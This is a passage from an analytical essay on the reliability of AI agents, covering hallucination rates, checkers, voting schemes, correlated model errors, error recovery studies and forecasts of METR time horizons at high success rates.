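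Real conversations show some of the same effect. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the number of correct claims per response and the percentage of claims that are wrong. GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and GPT-5 main made 5.9. Their error rates were 12.9% and 9.6%, so GPT-5 main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per response and 0.9 fewer correct ones. GPT-5 thinking did better than o3, with 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones. Part of the gain in precision came from making fewer claims, though users may want shorter answers.

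More recent models also know more. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered about 70% of questions correctly on both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, a test covering 42 economically relevant subjects. But a model that knows more doesn't necessarily recognise what it doesn't know. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but on the rest it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining. In November, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model had the lowest hallucination rate among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. These are short questions, so the figures don't measure factual precision in long texts.

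### How texts differ from agents' tasks

Repeated attempts help less with missing facts than with slips. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. The answers varied as they would with slips, but there was no reason to expect a fourth attempt to succeed.

A false claim also does less damage than a wrong action. A biography with the wrong date of birth can be accurate in every other respect, but in Serval's ledger experiment, one wrong number made every later record number wrong. Factual precision averages over all claims, including those after an error, so it differs from the per-step accuracy that determines whether an agent finishes a task. A text with 98% precision may be quite useful, while an agent that gets 98% of steps right and can't repair its mistakes will usually fail a 100-step task.

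In some texts, a single false claim can cause serious trouble. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations. An agent that relies on a false claim can also take a wrong action, such as ordering the wrong part because it misremembered the model number.

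Agents have less freedom than models writing text to avoid what they can't do. A model can omit a date it doesn't know and still produce a good biography, but an agent changing a flight needs the fare rules. If it doesn't know them, it has to look them up, ask someone or stop.

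## Checking, retrying and voting

An agent can finish more tasks than its per-step accuracy implies if something catches its mistakes before they do lasting damage. The check might be automatic tests, a second model, the agent's own review or a vote among several answers.

### A checker with retries

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability e, and a checker inspects each result before the agent moves on. The checker catches a share d of the wrong results and never rejects a right one. After a rejection, the agent tries the step again from the same starting point. Each try produces a right result with probability 1 − e, a wrong result that the checker misses with probability e(1 − d), or a rejection with probability ed. Only the first two outcomes end the step, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

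e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If e is 1% and d is 90%, the error rate per step after checking and retrying is about 0.1%. The 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 687, roughly tenfold, although the agent is no more accurate on each try. The agent needs only 1.009 tries per step on average, so most of the extra work is checking every result.

Real checkers also reject some correct results. If this one rejected 20% of them, the horizon would still be about 550 steps, but the agent would need an average of 1.26 tries per step.

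The formula assumes that every retry has a fresh chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent can't do 1% of steps and always gets the others right. On a hard step, it will produce wrong results until the checker accepts one, which takes ten tries on average. The error rate among accepted steps therefore remains 1%. Limiting retries works better. If the agent stops and asks for help after three rejections, a person will see 73% of the steps it can't do.

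*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests six leading models as checkers on 600 software-engineering runs, about half of them faulty. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs but also, judging by its published precision, about 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the faulty runs and 17% of the good ones. If an agent fails a quarter of its tasks at random, retrying until GPT-5.5 approves would cut the failure rate to about 12% and take an average of 2.6 runs per task. Using Opus 4.6 as the checker would cut the failure rate only to 22%.

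Retrying a single step instead of a whole run requires knowing which step went wrong. On the faulty software runs, the best of the six models identified the first mistake only 27% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for this job, which did better than the much larger ones. When Scout picked the best of several runs, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 82% to 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, success reached 78.0%, only slightly above the best single agent's 76.8% without Scout.

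### A million moves without a mistake

Where no checker exists, several answers to the same question can be checked against one another. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out all the moves in one answer fail far sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a 50% chance of getting through about 130 moves, according to Raju and Netrapalli's fit.

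Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the procedure for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt, so no call had to process a long history.

For each move, the software kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, and that all the wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

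1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a lead moves up or down by one until it reaches k in either direction. With 99% accuracy and a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins about one time in a million. The chance of getting all s moves right is the expression above raised to the power s. The table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of a flawless run.

| Accuracy of one sample | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps | 1 billion steps |
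|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to s × ln(s). If each sample is correct with probability p, a step takes about k/(2p − 1) samples, which is roughly ten at 90% accuracy and three at 99.9%. The samples for one step can run at the same time, so voting need not make the task take much longer.

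This low cost depends on keeping the steps small. If each call had to produce m moves, two samples would agree only if all m moves matched, and the cost of a useful vote per move would grow as 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves at a time would multiply that cost by 2.7, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

The software also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. In trials, the error rate was about 0.1% for answers of normal length but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average accuracy, because they were rare. The more important effect was to reduce the number of moves on which the first two samples were both wrong. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead, the first two samples were both wrong on many more moves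 than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

The system solved the puzzle without error using a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. At one error per thousand moves, the model would have had practically no chance of doing so without voting.

One move took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disc for the top one. The right answer still won, but for some reason this position made that misreading much more likely than usual.

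The experiment shows that voting can remove slips almost completely, at modest cost, when a task has the right structure. The researchers supplied the procedure and divided it into steps. Each move needed only a short prompt, and the software could compare answers by checking whether they were identical. In a software project, by contrast, a step may depend on dozens of earlier decisions, and two correct programs may look quite different. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents that decided how to divide the work themselves solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

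Above all, voting needs the right answer to be the most common one. If a sample is right only 40% of the time and the wrong samples agree, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. In tests on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both runs, so its errors were close to independent. Errors aren't always this independent, and Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely improved models' running totals.

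### Mistakes that voters share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the shares are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both checkers. With a correlation of 0.3, 2.5% do. If the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, so the weaker checker adds nothing.

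Using models from different developers doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than the correlation.

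Adding voters has a similar limit. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N equally accurate voters with correlation ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

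Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84% on multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone scored 91%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but voting selects the most common answer, which was sometimes wrong. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this happens more often than one would estimate from correlations between pairs of models. On open-ended maths, coding and science questions, it was 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as that estimate.

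An agent is likely to have the same blind spots when it checks its work as when it did the work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same error either into a model's own answer or into the user's message. Across 14 models without extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models could often fix such errors but didn't try to without a prompt.

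Tsui had planted those errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. A checker that catches 10% of mistakes lengthens the horizon by about 11%.

### How often agents repair their own mistakes

Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents recovered from mistakes they made during ordinary work. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks to see whether the agent fixed each one. *GTAGym* (2026) has agents play a video game and allows them ten decisions to recover from their first error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved the state of an environment just after an agent's error and had 12 models continue from there. The recovery rates differ widely, partly because the studies define recovery differently.

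| Study and setting | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Locating Hidden Failures*, coding | The agent still solves the task after its first mistake | 72% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures*, command-line tasks | The same | 19% |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | The agent fixes the particular error | 55% |
| Duan and colleagues, web tasks | The same | 33% |
| *GTAGym*, game tasks | The agent recovers from its first error within ten decisions | 32% |
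| Dokme and colleagues, best model | The agent fixes the error, damages nothing else and finishes the task; where there is a user, it also tells them | 16% |

The difference between coding and command-line tasks has little to do with how well agents notice their mistakes. In coding, they overlooked the first mistake 76% of the time, but failing tests and error messages often led them to a fix anyway. In command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but couldn't fix it. Across the study, agents noticed a mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven. Much of agents' apparent ability to recover therefore comes from checks provided by their environment.

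Evidence of a mistake is often available but goes unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often such evidence prevents a failure.

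An agent can finish a task without repairing its mistake. In Dokme and colleagues' tests on everyday phone and web apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. Their 16% also includes errors that nobody could have fixed. Of the 129 saved errors, they showed that 57 were fixable and 15 were not, but couldn't tell whether the rest were fixable.

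Agents that recover from errors usually do so quickly. Duan and colleagues found that the typical repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Fixing only some of the errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some and 21% of those in which they fixed none. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), most agents did worse when allowed more steps to restore a computer whose state researchers had disturbed.

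### Newer models and reinforcement learning

Duan and colleagues' data let us compare two models from the same developer, released about seven months apart in 2025. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Desktop tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of errors repaired | 46% | 66% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

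The newer model made about half as many errors and repaired a larger share of them, so the number left unrepaired fell by a factor of three. The repair rates hardly change when the comparison includes only tasks on which both models and a third, Kimi K2.5, made errors: 44% for the older model and 64% for the newer one. This comparison covers only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Tsui's gap between how well models correct a user's errors and how well they correct their own didn't shrink consistently with model size, but training a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76%.

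Reinforcement learning seems to improve recovery from errors in particular. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-4B before and after training on whole tasks, scoring each version's next action in the same situations. On ordinary steps, the trained version did better in only 47% of coding situations and 43% of situations in FrozenLake, a grid-crossing puzzle. Right after an inserted error, it did better in 67% of coding situations and 66% of FrozenLake situations. Training also raised the success rate from those error states, from 23% to 39% in coding and from 39% to 51% in FrozenLake.

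During the training on coding, scores for whole tasks rose while scores for single steps fell slightly, so an agent can complete more tasks without making fewer mistakes. The gain depended on having enough turns to fix mistakes, and it shrank or even reversed when Zhu and colleagues tightly limited the number of turns. Such training could make an agent worse at work where a wrong action can't be undone. The result comes from one small model, so it may not hold for leading ones.

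### Limits on retrying

Software can take over part of the repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of an agent's context and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks.

Returning an agent to an earlier state restores only the environment the system controls. It doesn't undo an email or payment that has already gone out, and Wang and colleagues point out that the restored agent may send it again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, so the new version may not match the old identifier. Voting also has to take place before the agent acts, because if each attempt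 made the payment, the money would be sent several times.

Returning to an earlier state also doesn't fix a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

### Is recovery reliability or a capability?

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems treat recovery as part of reliability. Wang and colleagues borrow their terms: an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is a wrong result for the user. Computer memory is reliable even though bits sometimes flip, because the hardware corrects them before anyone reads them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* takes this view of agents and argues that catching the first mistake matters more than making fewer mistakes. This view suits customers,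 who care more about whether the work is right than how many corrections it took.

Recovery is arguably a capability, because some agents can't do it even with help. Dokme and colleagues told models that an error had occurred, where it was or how to repair it. On 19 fixable errors in a test of function calls, the 12 models made 10 corrections in 228 attempts without help. Telling them about the error or its location changed almost nothing. Repair instructions raised the number to 70, but only 37 of those runs were complete recoveries. With instructions on 18 fixable errors in customer service, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13, while Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 but fully recovered from none. Of the 57 fixable errors in total, 12 were never corrected by any model. Hamilton also treats recovery as a skill, suggesting that people's success curves fall slowly because people are better at correcting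 mistakes.

Repeated runs could show whether an agent lacks the ability to repair a certain kind of error or only uses it unreliably. The models Tsui tested seem to have the ability, since they often corrected themselves, but only after the word "Wait". Dokme and colleagues ran each model only once on each error with each kind of help, so their results can't show how many failed recoveries would have succeeded on another try.

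Error repair is a capability, and it makes an agent more consistent at the larger task. An agent can therefore become more reliable at long tasks by learning to recover from errors, even if it still makes mistakes on individual steps as often as before.

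## Forecasting task lengths at high reliability

Few companies would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed half the time. METR mainly reports 50% horizons because, as Ord notes, that is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly. Estimating the length of tasks an agent can do with 99% or 99.9% reliability requires extending a fitted curve to much shorter tasks, and the result depends heavily on the choice of curve.

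The formulas given earlier for a constant hazard and for METR's log-logistic curve convert a 50% horizon, h, into the horizon t_p for any other success rate p. For a Weibull curve with shape κ, the conversion is

t_p = h × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

The table applies all three formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last row uses the slope implied by METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6.

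| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min | 83 s |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 4 h | 1 h 47 min | 10 min | 58 s |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 3 h 10 min | 1 h 5 min | 2 min 16 s | 5 s |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 h 35 min | 25 min | 27 s | 0.6 s |

All four curves give the same 50% horizon. The longest and shortest 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three, the 99% horizons by a factor of 30, and the 99.9% horizons by a factor of more than 140. Half a second of expert work barely counts as a task, so the 99.9% result mostly reflects how far the formula extrapolates beyond anything METR can test.

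The curves diverge because the chance of failure falls at a different rate in each as tasks get shorter. With a constant hazard, a short task's chance of failure is proportional to its length, so cutting failures to a tenth requires tasks a tenth as long. With a Weibull shape of 0.7, the chance of failure is proportional to length raised to the power 0.7, so tasks must be 27 times shorter. With a log-logistic slope of 0.6, they must be 46 times shorter.

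Data from longer tasks can't settle the matter, because the second and third curves in the table differ by at most about three percentage points for tasks of 4 to 32 hours, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. The twentyfold gap that Ord reported would correspond to comparing a Weibull curve with a shape of about 0.56 to a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.

Testers could measure a 99% horizon directly. An agent that completes 299 different tasks without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on such tasks is at least 99%. Showing a 99.9% success rate would take almost 3,000 tasks. The tasks have to be different because repeated runs on one task tend to have the same result. Each task would take people only minutes. Timing one person on 300 ten-minute tasks would take about 50 hours, far less than timing them on a few dozen week-long tasks. It is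 harder to make sure that much less than 1% of the tasks are broken or wrongly graded.

Such a test might also reveal a kind of failure that none of the four curves allows for. If an agent has a 1% chance of misreading the instructions of any task, however short, it can't reach 99% reliability at any task length, so its 99% horizon is zero even if its 50% horizon is a month.

### From ratios to waiting times

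If all horizons double in the same time D, the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons never changes. The 99% horizon then reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by

wait = D × log₂(h / t_99)

Ord applied this reasoning in 2025, assuming a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time. He estimated a wait of about four years for 99% reliability and six years for 99.9%, with two more years for each further nine. (The formula gives 3.6 and 5.5 years before rounding.) The next table repeats the calculation with the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November 2026 update.

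| Curve | Wait for 80% | Wait for 99% | Wait for 99.9% | Wait for 99% at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6 months | 22 months | 34 months | 43 months |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 7 months | 24 months | 36 months | 46 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 8 months | 31 months | 49 months | 61 months |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 12 months | 40 months | 60 months | 77 months |

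For a Weibull curve, the wait is the constant-hazard wait divided by the shape, so a shape of 0.7 makes it 43% longer at every success rate. Faisal reports a task length of one working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that is a 50% horizon, agents would complete week-long tasks 99% of the time by about September 2028 under a constant hazard, June 2029 under the Weibull curve and March 2030 under the shallowest curve.

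These dates assume that horizons at all reliability levels grow at the same rate. METR's 50% and 80% horizons did in its 2025 data, but published figures for later models suggest that the 80% horizon may have fallen behind, and neither trend is much evidence about the 99% horizon. If an agent has a constant hazard today and its 99% horizon doubles only every six months, that horizon would take 37 months instead of 22 to reach the current 50% horizon. And if a fixed rate of misread instructions keeps success below 99% at every task length, growth in the 50% horizon won't help until developers reduce that rate.

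Errors in the 50% horizon matter less. METR wrote in January 2026 that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for the newest models. An error of a factor of two shifts a projected date by only one doubling time.

The type of work can affect a forecast as much as the required success rate. In the same note, METR says that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both doubled every 3.6 months, visual computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months at the same success rate. Under a constant hazard rate, it would take about as long to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length.

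### Tasks of the same length

A horizon can refer to an agent's chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length or on a randomly chosen task of that length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates the two with a model from educational testing, where it is used to estimate students' abilities from questions of unequal difficulty. In this model, a task's difficulty depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on random variation specific to that task.

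The two definitions agree at 50% but not at 80%. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks of some length, 20% on a harder quarter and 98% on an easier quarter. The harder and easier tasks are equally far from the typical ones in log-odds, but the chance of success falls by 60 percentage points on the harder tasks and rises by only 18 on the easier ones, so the average is about 70%. If the typical chance were 50%, the same differences in log-odds would give 6% on the harder tasks and 94% on the easier ones, and the average would be 50%.

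Moss estimated that the 80% horizon is about ten or more times longer on typical tasks than on randomly chosen ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's headline numbers overstate what agents can do at 80% reliability, since a user who hands over a task doesn't know whether it is typical.

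Two METR researchers, Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, objected in the comments that METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks at each length, so the hard tasks already lower the curve and make it shallower. The curve is therefore closer to describing a random task than a typical one, and Moss conceded the point. Kwa also gave three 80% horizons for what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes, and Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and five minutes for random ones.

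Barry had built a similar model and reached the opposite conclusion about METR's figures. His 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. If an expert estimates one hour for a task that takes four, the agent's failures make the task look unusually hard for its length. Moss's model treats estimated and measured times alike, so it counts such errors as real variation between tasks. Barry based his horizons only on tasks that METR had timed people doing.

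This seems a good reason to doubt the size of Moss's gap, though not its existence. The agreement between METR's repeated runs shows that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But two careful models of nearly the same data give different 80% horizons, one above METR's figure and one below it. Moss thinks the 80% results depend largely on the analyst's prior assumptions. A 99% horizon depends on them even more.

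Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three Hazards under One Horizon* (October 2026) reaches a related conclusion, stated in its full title, that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of agent failure is right, but every high-reliability forecast does. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar argues that constant hazards, step-by-step errors and log-logistic curves describe different levels of the same data, so evidence for one account needn't count against another.

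Mahendrakar recommends that testers run each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of success rates across tasks, and that they build realistic tasks in versions of different lengths. The distribution would be particularly useful for forecasts, because it would show how an agent that averages 90% has to improve to reach 99%. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, it has to fail a tenth as often, but if it always fails the same tenth of the tasks, it has to learn to do nine-tenths of the tasks it fails.

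### Comparing agents with people

People don't complete long tasks 99% of the time either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success rate with the human one. An agent's human-relative horizon is the longest task on which it succeeds at least as often as the people METR tested. On METR's curves, that is the length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one:

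ln(t) = (b × ln(h) − b_H × ln(h_H)) / (b − b_H)

where h and b are the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and h_H and b_H are the human ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the human one 98 minutes. Because the human curve is shallower, people overtook GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours.

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On an exponential trend, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

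Growth could also be faster than exponential. As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the human-relative horizon becomes infinite, meaning that the agent does at least as well as people at every length. A fixed 50% horizon can become infinite only if success stops falling with length. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fitted the human-relative data much better than an exponential, but this result was sensitive to which models were included, and the analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

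The main objection is to the human data. METR has said that its participants lacked good incentives to finish long tasks, and its human curve puts their success rate at only 22% on 16-hour tasks. The essay tests stronger baselines by making the human curve shallower.

| Human success at 16 hours | Projected date when agents match people at every length | Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon |
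|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | September 2026 | 444 billion minutes |
| 50% | December 2026 | 36 minutes |
| 80% | April 2027 | – |

Changing the baseline barely moves the projected dates, but those projections use data from before Opus 4.5. The same change reduces Opus 4.5's horizon from about 840,000 years by a factor of 12 billion. On METR's curves, people and Opus 4.5 would each succeed at an 840,000-year task roughly once in 200,000 attempts. The essay warns against taking the 840,000-year figure seriously and calls for better human data.

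A more basic problem is that the human-relative horizon can rise when an agent becomes less dependable on short tasks. Opus 4.5's curve was almost as shallow as the human one, and a commenter suspected that this came from surprisingly poor results on some tasks far shorter than its horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the figure METR first reported for Opus 4.5, lowering the slope from 0.84 to 0.58 shrinks the 80% horizon from 55 minutes to 26. The same change raises the human-relative horizon from a day and a half to hundreds of billions of minutes.

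The same commenter pointed out that the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, it was 5.5 for the original GPT-4, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reply pointed to a regression on OpenAI's instruction-trained models that did find slopes approaching the human one, but with a p-value of about 0.04, this result is weak support for a projection to infinity.

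Comparing an agent with people is still the right test when an employer is choosing between them for the same job, but it can't show whether the agent will do the work correctly without supervision. On METR's human curve, an agent could match people on 16-hour tasks while failing more than three-quarters of them.

### Reliability levels in timeline models

Forecasting when AI will automate AI research requires choosing both a task length and a success rate. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the AI 2027 forecast projects METR's 80% horizon and uses a wide range of lengths as possible thresholds for human-level work. For the AI Futures Model, which comes from the same group, Moss uses 125 years of human work as the threshold for an automated coder, and calculates when horizons would reach that length and when they would reach one month.

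| Length and trend | 50% | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, exponential | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 |
| One month, quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| One month, power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 125 years, exponential | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| 125 years, quadratic | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| 125 years, power law | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

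The quadratic and power-law trends speed up over time. All three trends fit the existing data about equally well. So does a fourth, in which progress levels off and the horizon almost never reaches either length.

Requiring an 80% success rate on a random task instead of 50% delays the forecast dates by 12 to 25 months. The delay is shorter on the accelerating trends because horizons are doubling faster by the time they reach these task lengths. The choice among these three trends changes the 50% date by ten months for one-month tasks, which is less than the effect of the success rate, and by 31 months for 125-year tasks, which is more.

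Moss says the distinction between typical and random tasks changes timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly true for the accelerating trends, but on the exponential trend the difference is 20 months. Barry's objection also applies to all these figures. The delays would be shorter with METR's ratio between the horizons instead of Moss's.

Because the tasks are so long, an 80% threshold for an automated coder still implies high reliability on shorter tasks. If the shape of the curve doesn't change, an agent that completes 125-year tasks 80% of the time would complete 5.6-year tasks 99% of the time under a constant hazard, or 1.5-year tasks with a Weibull shape of 0.7. Requiring 99% reliability at 125 years would add 16 to 23 months to the forecast if the task length agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months.

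It isn't clear that year-long tasks exist. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that very few jobs are intrinsically a year long. A month of software work can usually be divided among several people, and a project that takes years nearly always can. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

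Her argument depends on the word "consistently". A 2,000-hour project contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. If every task has to succeed the first time, the project succeeds 78% of the time when per-task reliability is 99%, and 0.4% of the time when it is 80%. At 80%, the agents would need to detect and redo the five tasks that fail on average. For such projects, a modest time horizon at high reliability could be worth more than a very long one at 50%.

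### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give slightly under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

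In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure them.

METR's November update suggests that the first forecast was too low and the second probably too high. A working week is about 40 hours, which was her original 80th percentile. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, most of the new human times are estimates, and Faisal's account doesn't include the success rate.

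The starting point mattered as much as the growth rate. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, five hours in mid-January would become about 46 hours by the end of the year, close to the reported figure, while twelve hours in early March would become about 80. METR's own checks suggest that the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, which would make a forecast based on it too high by the same proportion.

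Opus 4.6's results also depend on whether one counts occasional or only reliable success. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths over eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone forecasting which tasks agents can do unsupervised would have started from the lower figure.

Cotra's January median was about 0.7 doublings below the reported figure, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. The choice between a constant hazard and a Weibull shape of 0.7 alone changes the 99% horizon by 2.6 doublings, or more than nine months of progress.

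## How much reliability autonomous work requires

The success rate an agent needs varies by job, depending on how valuable a success is, how much harm a failure does, and whether anyone can catch the failure in time. Forecasts, however, usually fix a rate, such as 80% or 99%, and predict when agents will reach it.

### When delegation pays

Call the gain from a successful task V, the loss from a failed one L, and the agent's chance of success p. Delegating the task yields pV − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

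p > L / (V + L)

If a success gains $100 and a failure loses $10,000, the agent must succeed just over 99% of the time to break even. The table gives the break-even rate for other ratios of loss to gain.

| Loss from failure, relative to the gain from success | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

A 50% success rate is enough only when the loss from a failure is no larger than the gain from a success. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in the loss requires about one more nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

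The formula compares the agent with leaving the task undone. Often the alternative is a person, who also makes mistakes. If the person succeeds with probability q and costs w more than the agent, the agent is the better choice when p > q − w/(V + L). For example, if the person succeeds 99.5% of the time and costs $50 more, and a failure loses $10,000, the agent can be only half a percentage point less reliable than the person. If a failure loses $100, the agent can be 25 points less reliable.

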